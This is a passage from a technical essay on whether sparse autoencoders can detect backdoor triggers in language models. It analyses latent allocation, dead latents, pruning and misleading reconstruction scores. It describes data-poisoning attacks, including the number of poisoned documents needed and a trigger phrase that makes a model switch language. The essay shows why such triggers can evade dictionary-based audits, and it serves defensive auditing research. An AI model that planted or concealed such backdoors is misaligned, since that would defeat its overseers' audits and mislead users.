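The amortisation gap means that when no latent responds to a trigger, the dictionary may have no suitable direction, or it may have one that the encoder fails to use. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* distinguishes recovering a feature's direction from recovering when the feature is active, and shows that neither guarantees the other. A decoder direction close to $v$ could thus belong to a latent that stays off when the trigger appears. The reverse may have happened in the run by Antoun and colleagues where a latent detected the French trigger perfectly but the spliced model never switched language. The latent's contribution to the reconstruction may have pointed in the wrong direction.

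Someone who has triggered examples can estimate $v$ and test whether the dictionary lacks the direction or the encoder missed it. She freezes the dictionary, ignores the encoder and searches for the best code for $v$ using a fixed number of latents, because with enough latents the search will always succeed. If one latent captures 90% of the squared length of $v$, the direction was in the dictionary and the encoder missed it. If fifty latents out of 131,072 capture only about 15% in a 4,096-dimensional model, the dictionary does no better than a random one, and it is fair to call the direction absent. A figure of 45% would be harder to interpret, since it could come from several related latents that each capture part of how the model represents the trigger. Running the search on $-v$ as well would cover the case where the trigger works by switching off a feature seen in training.

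If a dictionary trained on clean text fails to represent $v$, the more likely explanation is that the dictionary doesn't contain $v$, since nothing in the training activations would have led it to learn that direction. In the synthetic tests of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, wrong directions in the dictionary were also a bigger problem than the encoder.

They also tried learning the dictionary by a classical method that runs a search on every training example. On Gemma-2-2B, classifiers built on the resulting codes averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE. This method could give an auditor better directions for the features that occur in her text. It can't supply a direction that none of her activations contain, and a longer search for latents to represent such a direction only adds unrelated ones to the list.

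## How common must a trigger be to get its own latent?

Searching an SAE's latents can't find a trigger's direction if the SAE never learned it, so it matters how often the training text must activate that direction before it gets a latent. An SAE has a limited number of latents, and training tends to use them where they reduce the loss most. A trigger is therefore more likely to get a latent if that latent would reduce the loss more than a latent for something else would.

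### What a latent is worth

Suppose a feature moves the activation by $a$ along a direction $v$ of length one, on a share $p$ of tokens, and no existing latent represents $v$. On each of those tokens, the feature adds $a^2$ to the squared error. A new latent with decoder direction $v$ and value $f$ would reduce this to $(a-f)^2$, but an L1 penalty would charge $\lambda f$ for it. The total is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, where it equals $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. Subtracting that from $a^2$ leaves a saving of $(a-\lambda/2)^2$ per token, so the latent lowers the expected loss by

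$$V = p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 \quad \text{when } a > \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the penalty for using the latent is larger than the reduction in reconstruction error, so the latent doesn't lower the loss, however common the feature is.

Other SAE designs change the formula only slightly. In a JumpReLU SAE with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, the new latent would lower the loss by $p(a^2 - \lambda)$. In a TopK SAE that already has $k$ active latents, turning on the new latent turns off another one. If that one was lowering the loss by $b^2$, the net reduction is $p(a^2 - b^2)$. For a strong feature, all of these formulas give a value close to $pa^2$.

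If the features are perpendicular to one another, their savings add up, so the best use of $N$ latents is to represent the $N$ features with the highest $V$. A feature's value is proportional to how often it appears and roughly proportional to the square of its strength. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a latent for an ordinary feature that has a strength of 1 and appears on one token in 10,000 is worth $10^{-4} \times 0.95^2 \approx 9.0 \times 10^{-5}$. A latent for a trigger that is a hundred times rarer but ten times stronger is worth about the same, $10^{-6} \times 9.95^2 \approx 9.9 \times 10^{-5}$. If the trigger appeared on only one token in a billion, it would need a strength of about 300 to match the ordinary feature.

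*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives a simpler version of this argument. In its discrete model, every feature has a strength of 1. The loss on a token with the feature is 1 if the feature has no latent and $\lambda$ if it has one, so giving a latent to a feature with frequency $p$ reduces the average loss by $p(1-\lambda)$. Since only $p$ varies, the $N$ latents go to the $N$ most frequent features. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss that more latents could still remove falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, making the dictionary four times wider halves that loss and gives latents to features eight times rarer.

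The model assumes that features are perpendicular and that each latent responds to only one feature. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions. They also show that a continuously varying feature could take up many latents, leaving fewer for rare features.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses the frequency rule as a working assumption, without testing it. Chanin trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features, assumed the SAEs had learned roughly the 4,096 most frequent features, and used the others as negative controls. Frequency is a good guide to a feature's value to the SAE in this dataset because the features have similar strengths. The data come from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), where average strengths range only from 4 to 5 while frequencies vary by a factor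 of 800.

A backdoor could easily be an exception to this pattern, because poisoning can give a very rare input a large effect on the model. Ranking features by frequency alone would then underestimate the trigger's chance of getting a latent.

### Rare and absent triggers

A trigger that appears on one token in a billion might still get a latent if its signal were strong enough or the dictionary wide enough. But if the trigger never appears in the training data ($p = 0$), $V$ is zero regardless of signal strength or dictionary width.

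The $p$ in the formula is a share of the SAE's training sample, not of the corpus it came from. A trigger that is rare on the web may not appear in that sample at all, in which case its $p$ is zero.

The required frequency also counts tokens that activate the direction without containing the trigger. Gaperon-8B usually switched to French even when the words of its trigger phrase were in a different order, so text with only some of those words might activate the direction slightly. Suppose related phrases activate it at a strength of 1, a tenth of the trigger's, on one token in 10,000. A latent for the direction would then be worth as much as the ordinary feature's latent above, even if the full trigger never appeared. The trigger could later make that latent fire strongly. Activations weaker than $\lambda/2$, or 0.05 in this example, would not help at any frequency.

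### The frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports an early measurement of how common a concept must be to get its own latent. The team trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE.

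"Scaling Monosemanticity" examined what determined whether a concept had a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The concepts were chosen to have unambiguous one-word names and a wide range of frequencies. To test for a latent, the researchers gave Sonnet a prompt containing the concept and took the five latents with the highest values on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each latent responded to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept. An explanation that mentioned Richard Feynman only as an example of a mid-20th-century physicist would not count as evidence of a latent for Feynman.

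The team estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of live latents. Many latents in the wider SAEs were dead, which left the three with roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million live latents. The threshold for the largest was a little below one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

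This is roughly what the allocation model predicts if word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the $n$-th most common concept is roughly proportional to $1/n$. If the $N$ latents go to the $N$ most common concepts, the threshold frequency is then proportional to $1/N$. Templeton and colleagues suggest this connection only as speculation. The model also predicts a sharp cutoff, whereas the measured probability rose gradually with frequency. Differences in strength or errors in the counts could explain the gradual rise. For example, a search for the element lead also counts uses of the verb.

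For backdoors, the main difficulty is that the SAEs' training data closely resembled Sonnet's own pretraining data. A concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other, so the team could not tell which mattered. The SAE might lack a latent for a rare element because its training text seldom mentioned the element (a low $p$), or because Sonnet had learned little about the element and represented it weakly (a low $a$). Poisoning can separate the two, since it can make the model respond strongly to something that the SAE's training text almost never contains. If weak representation partly explains why rare concepts lacked latents, the threshold overstates how common a trigger must be.

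The counts may also err in the other direction, by greatly understating how many tokens the concepts near the threshold were active on. They cover only mentions of a name, but many of Sonnet's latents for countries also fire on descriptions of the country. If the counts are too low, a trigger whose direction is active on a single token would have to appear more often than they suggest to justify its own latent.

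The reconstruction can also contain information about something that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which two latents could specify together, one for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York State. Some of the boroughs without their own latents may be represented this way. A combination of latents would be less likely to capture a trigger-specific direction, which may overlap little with familiar directions.

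### Learning from few examples

The value of a latent determines whether an ideal dictionary would contain it, but training may fail to reach that dictionary because a rare feature gives it few examples to learn from. Rarity itself need not prevent recovery. Cui, Zhang and colleagues prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE recovers the true features when all of them are extremely sparse, and that otherwise some features generally shrink or vanish.

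Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, work out how much this slows learning. For an isolated feature, the average update to the latent's decoder direction is proportional to $p$. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the error in that direction after $t$ steps is therefore

$$\text{error}(t) = \text{error}(0)\; e^{-\eta p t}.$$

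If a feature that appears on one token in 10,000 takes 1,000 steps to learn to a given accuracy, a feature that is a hundred times rarer takes 100,000 steps. Both need the same number of occurrences, because the error depends only on the product $pt$. Templeton and colleagues likewise reasoned that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature, the training data required grows in proportion to the number of features it must learn.

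SAE training commonly uses Adam, an optimiser that partly compensates for rarity by dividing each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, under Adam, the slowest direction still takes at least as many times longer than the fastest as the square root of the ratio of their frequencies. The feature that is a hundred times rarer would then take at least 10,000 steps instead of 100,000.

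Both results probably understate how hard it is for a trigger to get its own latent, because both rest on the assumption that the latents already fire on the right tokens. At the start of training, it's possible that no latent responds to the trigger's direction, and a latent that stays off gets no update from the reconstruction error. The result for Adam also relies on stable averages of the gradients, which can't form for a feature that appears only a few times in a training run.

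Vafaii and colleagues then tested how well several methods learn rare features on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, which has 16,384 features. They used 16,384 latents, so under the allocation model every feature should have received one. They matched latents to features and used F1 to score how accurately each latent detected its feature. F1 is lowered by both misses and false alarms, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

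| Method | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter | F1, rarest quarter, modified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.64 | 0.52 | not tested |
| Matching pursuit | 0.78 | 0.82 | not tested |
| BeFOND | 0.97 | 0.95 | not tested |

BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a whole batch instead of to each token, and Matryoshka SAEs train a series of nested dictionaries. The matching pursuit SAE uses a search instead of an encoder. The last column gives results from single runs in which the team added measures to prevent dead latents and also changed the sparsity and learning-rate settings. The large improvements show that ordinary training left much of the dictionary's capacity unused; about half of the JumpReLU latents were dead in the original runs.

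BeFOND, the method Vafaii and colleagues propose, has no encoder either. For each input, it repeatedly updates the probability that each latent is active, so that a latent becomes less likely to be active as others account for the same evidence. Its learning rule also corrects for how often each latent fires. This correction seems to matter a great deal. A version that chose latents the same way but used ordinary gradient learning scored lower on rare features after 100,000 updates than the full method did after 1,000, although the team tuned the two separately. BeFOND took roughly 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

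These results are encouraging for rare features, but even the benchmark's least frequent feature is active on about one sample in 2,000, or around 100,000 times in a training run of 200 million samples. A planted trigger might appear a handful of times. The benchmark also gives every feature its own latent, which is not realistic for a language model. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents on the same kind of data, none scored above about 0.88, and matching pursuit recovered the true features poorly. They attribute such failures partly to latents that mix several features when there are fewer latents than features.

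### How often a planted trigger would turn up

An attacker may need only a few hundred poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens to teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

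Suppose an auditor trains her SAE on 4 billion tokens drawn at random from the poisoned corpus. This amount is realistic because the Gemma Scope SAEs that Vafaii and colleagues used for comparison were trained on 4 billion tokens at the smallest width and 8 billion at larger ones. The expected number of poisoned documents in her sample is 250 times the share of the corpus she draws.

| Size of the corpus (tokens) | Tokens per trigger | Poisoned documents in the sample | Chance of none |
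|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 48 million | 83 | almost 0 |
| 260 billion | 1.04 billion | 3.8 | 2% |
| 10 trillion | 40 billion | 0.1 | 90% |

The first two rows match the standard amounts of training data for the smallest and largest models that Souly and colleagues trained. The last row assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a much larger corpus, which they did not test. If so, an SAE for a model trained on that corpus would probably have no triggers in its training sample, even though the auditor drew the sample from the poisoned corpus.

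In the 260-billion-token case, the trigger would appear about once per billion tokens, so the sample would probably contain about four triggers. The SAE would have to learn the direction from those four, whereas the language model learned the backdoor from 250 documents. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, an SAE needs about a billion live latents to give a concept this rare its own latent. The trigger would be about 8,000 times too rare for an SAE with 131,072 latents, even if all of them were live.

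A strong signal probably couldn't make up for that. Templeton and colleagues used $\lambda = 5$ and rescaled the activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions, so a typical activation in a model with 4,096 dimensions would have a length of about 64. Even if the trigger's signal were that large, its latent would save only about 600 times as much per occurrence as a latent for an ordinary feature with a strength of 5. But with 12 million live latents, the trigger would be only about 90 times too rare, and a strength of about 26 would make up for that. That strength is conceivable for a backdoor, if training could find the direction from so few examples.

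The backdoor's output may be easier for an SAE to learn than its trigger. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion, and the auditor's sample would include around 6,500 of those tokens. If some direction stayed active throughout the gibberish, it could be more than a thousand times as common as the trigger. That might be common enough to get its own latent in an SAE with 12 million live latents, though probably not in one with 131,072. But the latent might also fire on other random text, and an auditor could easily mistake it for a latent about corrupted web pages.

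If an attacker poisons the fine-tuning data instead, the pretraining corpus contains no triggers, so $p = 0$ for an SAE trained on a sample of that corpus unless related text activates the direction. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

An attacker might plant more than the minimum number of documents, because Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor. Planting ten times as many in the 260-billion-token corpus would put about 38 in the auditor's sample. Triggers were far more common in the Gaperon experiments, where even the lower of the two trigger shares, about 0.02% of the SAE's training data, was more than a hundred times the 0.00016% here.

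## Do more latents help, and what do the dead ones do?

An auditor might hope to catch a rare trigger by training a wider SAE, since the extra latents can represent rarer concepts. But the extra latents can also split common concepts more finely, and in some SAEs a large share of the latents are dead, meaning they never fire. An auditor could see the dead latents as spare room for a trigger, or suspect that one of them already represents it.

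### Finer latents for common features

In feature splitting, an SAE spreads one concept over several latents. For example, it might represent a bird's striped belly with one latent for stripes and another for bellies (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*). Splitting also happens when a larger dictionary replaces a general latent with several specific ones. Sometimes the general latent remains but misses some cases. A latent for words starting with L, for instance, may stay off on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent (Paulo and Belrose, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*).

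Splitting a latent into more specific ones could describe a trigger phrase more precisely without exposing the backdoor. A narrow SAE might have one latent for Latin, while a wider one has separate latents for hymns, legal phrases and the filler text on unfinished web pages. These latents would describe "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" better, but still wouldn't represent the signal that makes Gaperon switch to French.

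Features that vary continuously could use up far more latents. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle. Each latent covered an arc, and SAEs with more latents covered the circle in shorter arcs, which slightly lowered the loss. Suppose the loss on such a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents, so that the $n$-th latent saves an amount proportional to $n^{-(1+\beta)}$. All other features need one latent each, and the $D$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $D^{-(1+\alpha)}$. In the best allocation, the last latent spent on the continuous feature saves as much as the last one spent on a new feature. If $\beta < \alpha$, nearly all of a large dictionary's $N$ latents go to the continuous feature, and the number of features with any latent grows only as

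$$D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, making the dictionary ten times wider gives latents to about 6 times as many features. The rarest feature with a latent is then 16 times rarer than before, compared with 32 times if there were no continuous feature. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, where only the most common feature was continuous, an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, and about 97% of its latents went to a single feature.

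Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this, since nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of a language model's features. They also found a reason to doubt it: when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped dividing the shape into ever smaller pieces, and extra latents soon stopped lowering the loss.

An SAE can also miss rare features even when it has enough latents for every feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. The most common feature appeared in about one in 16 samples, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. A TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, and three other designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. When every feature was equally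 common, TopK recovered almost all of them but the other three designs recovered almost none, so rarity wasn't the only reason those three missed features.

### How much depends on the random seed

The latents an SAE learns also depend on its random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They counted a latent as shared if comparing encoder directions and comparing decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their latents.

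The figure was 42% for SAEs with about 32,000 latents on a much smaller model, Pythia 160M. Even across nine seeds, about 35% of those latents appeared in only one SAE. Longer training increased the overlap, but adding more latents reduced it. The latents that fired least often tended to have no counterpart in other SAEs, although many that fired often had none either.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual latents reappear in other SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. They used a looser rule, counting a latent as reappearing if any latent in the other SAE had a similar decoder direction. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Training on up to 10 billion tokens still left about 8% in this unstable group.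 SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed activations less accurately.

A trigger phrase is a rare string of characters, so a latent for it would probably resemble the unstable ones and might appear in one training run but not the next. Unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones on average, and they responded more often to surface patterns such as word fragments and capital letters. Automatically written explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones.

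Training several SAEs would therefore improve an auditor's chances if her text contained some triggers. If each run has a 5% chance of producing the latent, ten runs have about a 40% chance of producing it at least once. But changing the seed doesn't change the text, so if the text never activates the trigger's direction, learning that direction wouldn't reduce the training loss with any seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different SAEs span similar subspaces, so a direction that one SAE has a latent for and another doesn't may still lie in the subspace that the other SAE's latents span. This doesn't help an auditor much, because the subspace has an effective dimension around 60% that of the whole activation space. Many directions lie largely inside a subspace that big, including directions unrelated to the training text.

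### A bigger dictionary also gives more false matches

The more latents an SAE has, the easier it is to find one that seems to represent a given concept. Klotz and colleagues measured this using bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as bill shape. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two image models, then looked for the latent, or group of up to three, that best predicted each attribute. As a control, they repeated the search with an untrained SAE with random weights. Its scores also rose steadily with the number of latents.

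They subtracted the untrained score from the results and added a stricter test, which used pairs of images edited to differ in one attribute. A latent that represents the attribute should switch on or off with the edit. For TopK SAEs trained on the outputs of the CLIP image model, the corrected score for matching bird attributes improved up to 2,048 latents, but the score on the edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. Extra width produced latents that correlated with the attributes but didn't respond when the attributes were edited.

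One rare attribute, purple underparts, seemed to have no latent. In a TopK SAE with 256 latents, none of the four images that most strongly activated the best-matching group showed a bird with purple underparts. Klotz and colleagues explain this by the attribute's rarity in the training images. But this is only one example, and an SAE with 256 latents could not have given each of the 312 attributes its own latent anyway.

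The same problem could mislead an auditor who has a few suspicious prompts. Suppose each latent fires on a random 10% of prompts, and she looks for latents that fire on all three suspicious prompts and on none of ten ordinary ones. A dictionary of 131,072 latents would contain about 46 of these by chance, and one with a million latents about 350. She would need more prompts before she could benefit from the extra width.

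A clear label also doesn't show that training found a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, but kept some of the weights random. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A language model could describe when these latents fired almost as well as it could for a normal SAE, with an average score of 0.88 compared with 0.90. In a JumpReLU SAE with about 160 active latents per token, the restriction reduced the explained variance only from 0.85 to 0.79. Freezing the decoder directions entirely reduced it to 0.58.

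Some of that 0.58 requires no learned directions. The earlier estimate for random dictionaries implies that the best 160 of 73,728 random latents would together capture around 40% of an arbitrary direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions. The results for the looser restriction are also less damaging to SAEs than they look, because a latent can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to that direction. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not of SAEs in general. An auditor therefore can't use good scores on clean text to show that a dictionary has the particular direction she needs.

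### Why a dead latent stays dead

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. Let $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$ be a latent's value before the activation function and $f_j = \sigma(z_j)$ its value afterwards. For one activation with reconstruction error $e$, the gradients of the squared error are

$$\frac{\partial \|e\|^2}{\partial d_j} = -2 f_j\, e, \qquad \frac{\partial \|e\|^2}{\partial w_j} = -2\,\sigma'(z_j)\,(e \cdot d_j)\, x .$$

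When a ReLU or TopK sets the latent to zero, both $f_j$ and $\sigma'(z_j)$ are zero, so both gradients vanish, even if the error points exactly along the latent's decoder direction. A latent that is off on every token therefore stays as it is, unless changes elsewhere in the SAE turn it on.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish two ways for a latent to be dead. Its value before the activation function may always be negative, or, in a TopK SAE, may be positive but never among the $k$ largest. They trace much of the problem to the average activation, $\mu$. If $\mu$ is large compared with the variation between tokens, a latent that initially points away from it has a negative value on every input. With the same SAE settings, almost no latents were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were dead for AlphaFold3,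 which predicts protein structures. Subtracting $\mu$ before training solved the problem at initialisation for nearly every model tested.

Early SAEs for large language models had many dead latents. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, which reduced the share to 7% in their SAE with 16 million latents. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were live.

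More recent rates are often much lower. Korznikov and colleagues report 0.1% for their normally trained SAEs, and Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried. The training method still matters. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports on SAEs with 9,216 latents trained on Gemini text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole passages. With 64 active latents, 29% of all latents were dead under ordinary training, compared with 0.4% after adding a loss designed to revive them.

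### Revival fits spare latents to the clean error

Resampling is one way to revive dead latents. Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for latents that had stopped firing and reset their encoder weights to match activations that the SAE reconstructed badly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes a version of this procedure. For each dead latent, the procedure picks a random activation, computes its reconstruction error and rescales the error to length one. It then uses the result as the latent's new decoder direction and a tenth of the result as the encoder row, and resets the encoder bias to zero.

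The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues instead gives dead latents a separate task during training:

1. Run the SAE normally and compute the error $e$.
2. Take the latents that haven't fired for 10 million tokens, and select the 512 with the highest values on this input.
3. Use only those latents to build a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of the error.
4. Add $\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$ to the training loss, multiplied by a small coefficient, typically 1/32.

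The extra loss gives dead latents gradients, so they can learn directions that the live latents miss, and it adds only about 10% to the computation. But Simon and colleagues point out that dead latents with negative values still get no gradient from it. They found that it mainly prevents more latents from reaching that state.

Resampling and the auxiliary loss both fit dead latents to errors on the training text. If the text never activates the trigger-specific direction $v$, the errors have essentially no component along $v$. Resampling therefore gives a latent a new direction nearly perpendicular to $v$. The auxiliary loss can remove a chance overlap with $v$, because selected dead latents that point slightly along $v$ add a component to $\hat{e}$ that $e$ doesn't have, and the gradient reduces it. Reviving dead latents improves the reconstruction of clean text, but it can't set any of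 them aside for a trigger.

Leaving the latents dead wouldn't reserve them either, because their directions would stay random and would be unlikely to include one close to $v$.

Revival could help slightly if the text contained a few triggers, because a trigger without a latent would produce a large error. Suppose a trigger appears once per billion tokens and resampling resets 10,000 latents using randomly chosen activations. The chance that any of them uses a triggered activation is about 1 in 100,000. If resampling instead chose activations in proportion to their squared error, and triggered activations had 100 times the average squared error, the chance would rise to about 1 in 1,000, so revival would not easily overcome the trigger's rarity.

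### Empty latents and rare ones

A latent may not fire on the text used to check it because it has learned nothing, or because it has learned something that is missing from that text. If a latent fires at an average rate of $r$ per token and its firings are independent, the chance that it doesn't fire in $W$ tokens is about $e^{-rW}$.

| Average firing rate | Silent for 10 million tokens | Silent for 100 million | Silent for 1 billion |
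|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 million tokens | 37% | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| Once in 100 million | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| Once in 1 billion | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A latent that fires once in 100 million tokens looks dead about 90% of the time by the common 10-million-token standard. Firings often cluster in a few documents, which makes long gaps between them even more likely. Some definitions would count such a latent as dead however much text the researcher used. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, count a latent as dead if it fires on fewer than one token in a million.

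But a latent that fires very rarely doesn't necessarily represent a rare concept. On their synthetic benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that some latents classed as dead over a million samples did fire occasionally. Even the benchmark's rarest feature is common enough that an accurate latent for it would have fired hundreds of times. They concluded that the SAEs had converged to poor solutions.

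Someone who has triggered prompts can check whether any latent that is silent on clean text fires on the trigger. At a 7% dead rate, an SAE with 131,072 latents has about 9,000 dead latents to check. Suppose the value of a latent with a random direction varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 1, which is realistic if a model has 4,096 dimensions and its activations typically lie about 64 units from their average. If the values follow a normal distribution, as in Simon and colleagues' analysis, their average must be about −5 or lower for the latent to stay negative on 10 million tokens. A trigger that moves the activation by 10 units along $v$ would raise even the best-aligned of 9,000 random latents by only about 0.6.

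A latent that has learned nothing should therefore usually not fire on the trigger either, so one that does fire has probably learned something related to the phrase. The evidence is weaker for a TopK latent whose value was already positive, because a small increase might put it among the $k$ largest. Simon and colleagues also found that real activations are sometimes more extreme than a normal distribution predicts. Testing other nonsense phrases would help show whether the latent responds to this trigger or to strange text in general.

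### What pruning would discard

Pruning dead latents makes an SAE smaller and shortens the list an auditor has to read. Deleting a latent that never fires on the test text leaves every reconstruction of that text unchanged, so no test on that text can show that pruning has removed something important.

If the SAE's training text never activated the trigger's direction, pruning probably removes little that would help find the trigger. The danger is greater if an auditor trains an SAE on the developer's corpus, which contains some triggers, and then prunes it using a separate sample of clean text. A latent that fires only on the trigger would not fire on that sample, so she would delete it. The signal it represented would then become part of the reconstruction error.

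Leaving dead latents unlabelled can have much the same effect as deleting them. Korznikov and colleagues excluded dead latents when they generated and scored descriptions. This is reasonable for measuring the quality of typical latents, but an auditor who searched only the labelled ones would miss any latent that responds only to a trigger.

Selecting latents by their effect on ordinary text is also risky, because a latent for a backdoor's trigger would have almost no effect on that text. Gerasimov and colleagues disabled random sets of stable and unstable latents, choosing four times as many unstable ones because they fire less often. Disabling the unstable latents still changed GPT-2's next-token predictions much less. In another experiment, they pooled latents from several SAEs and built new dictionaries from the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, these dictionaries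 reconstructed activations about as well as a normal SAE. They are useful for studying a model's ordinary behaviour, but they could omit a trigger latent if it isn't reproducible.

Dead latents take little memory to keep. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, 9,000 latents have about 75 million weights, roughly 1% as many as an 8-billion-parameter language model. They are harder to interpret, because there are no examples of text on which they fire. An auditor can still list them separately and check whether any fire when she finds a suspicious prompt.

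## How can one tell that a direction is missing?

An SAE that lacks an important direction might score badly on the usual tests of quality. The most common score is explained variance, which compares the average squared reconstruction error with the average squared distance of activations from their mean. If the first is 20% of the second, the SAE explains 80% of the variance.

Explained variance and the model's loss with the SAE spliced in are both averages over text, so missing a rare direction hardly affects either. Suppose activations typically lie 64 units from their mean, and an SAE misses all 10 units of a trigger's signal. If the trigger appears once per billion tokens, this lowers the explained variance by about two parts in 100 billion. On text without the trigger, it makes no difference. Even on the triggered token, the missing signal is only 2.4% of the squared distance from the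 mean.

A good reconstruction score doesn't even show that an SAE has learned the features its text does contain. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test with rare and common features, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them missed more than 90% of the features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a toy model in which an SAE built from the true features reconstructs activations less accurately than a trained SAE with the wrong ones. This happens when the SAE is allowed fewer latents per token than there are features present, because mixing features then reduces the error.

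Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to behaviour. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared error measures distance in activation space, not whether one can still read a given property from the reconstruction. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs on one layer of Gemma-3 1B. It reports almost no correlation between an SAE's reconstruction error on a prompt and two measures of how well its latents' separate effects on the output predict their combined effect.

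### Massive activations

In some models, explained variance is misleading for another reason. Massive activations are unusually large values in a few entries of the activation vector, mostly on a few tokens. They can put nearly all the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, separate the variance along PC1 from the rest, which they call content variance. If PC1 has a share $w$ of the variance and $U$ is the unexplained fraction, then

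$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{content}} .$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the total unexplained variance is roughly $(1-w)\,U_{\text{content}}$. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside PC1. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for that layer therefore explained 99.96% of the total variance, even though they left 33% of the content variance unexplained.

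The size of the problem depends on the model and on how its SAEs process activations. For the released Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs, the unexplained fraction is a few percent higher outside PC1 than overall. For Gemma Scope 2, it is about twice as high. For Qwen Scope, it is about 99 times as high, but removing the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths almost eliminates the gap.

As a remedy, Delisle and Tan subtract the PC1 component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the content error for Qwen-2.5-7B by about a third, but left about 22% of the content variance unexplained. The corrected score is still an average over the text the researcher chose, so it can't reveal a direction that the text never activates.

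### What the reconstruction error contains

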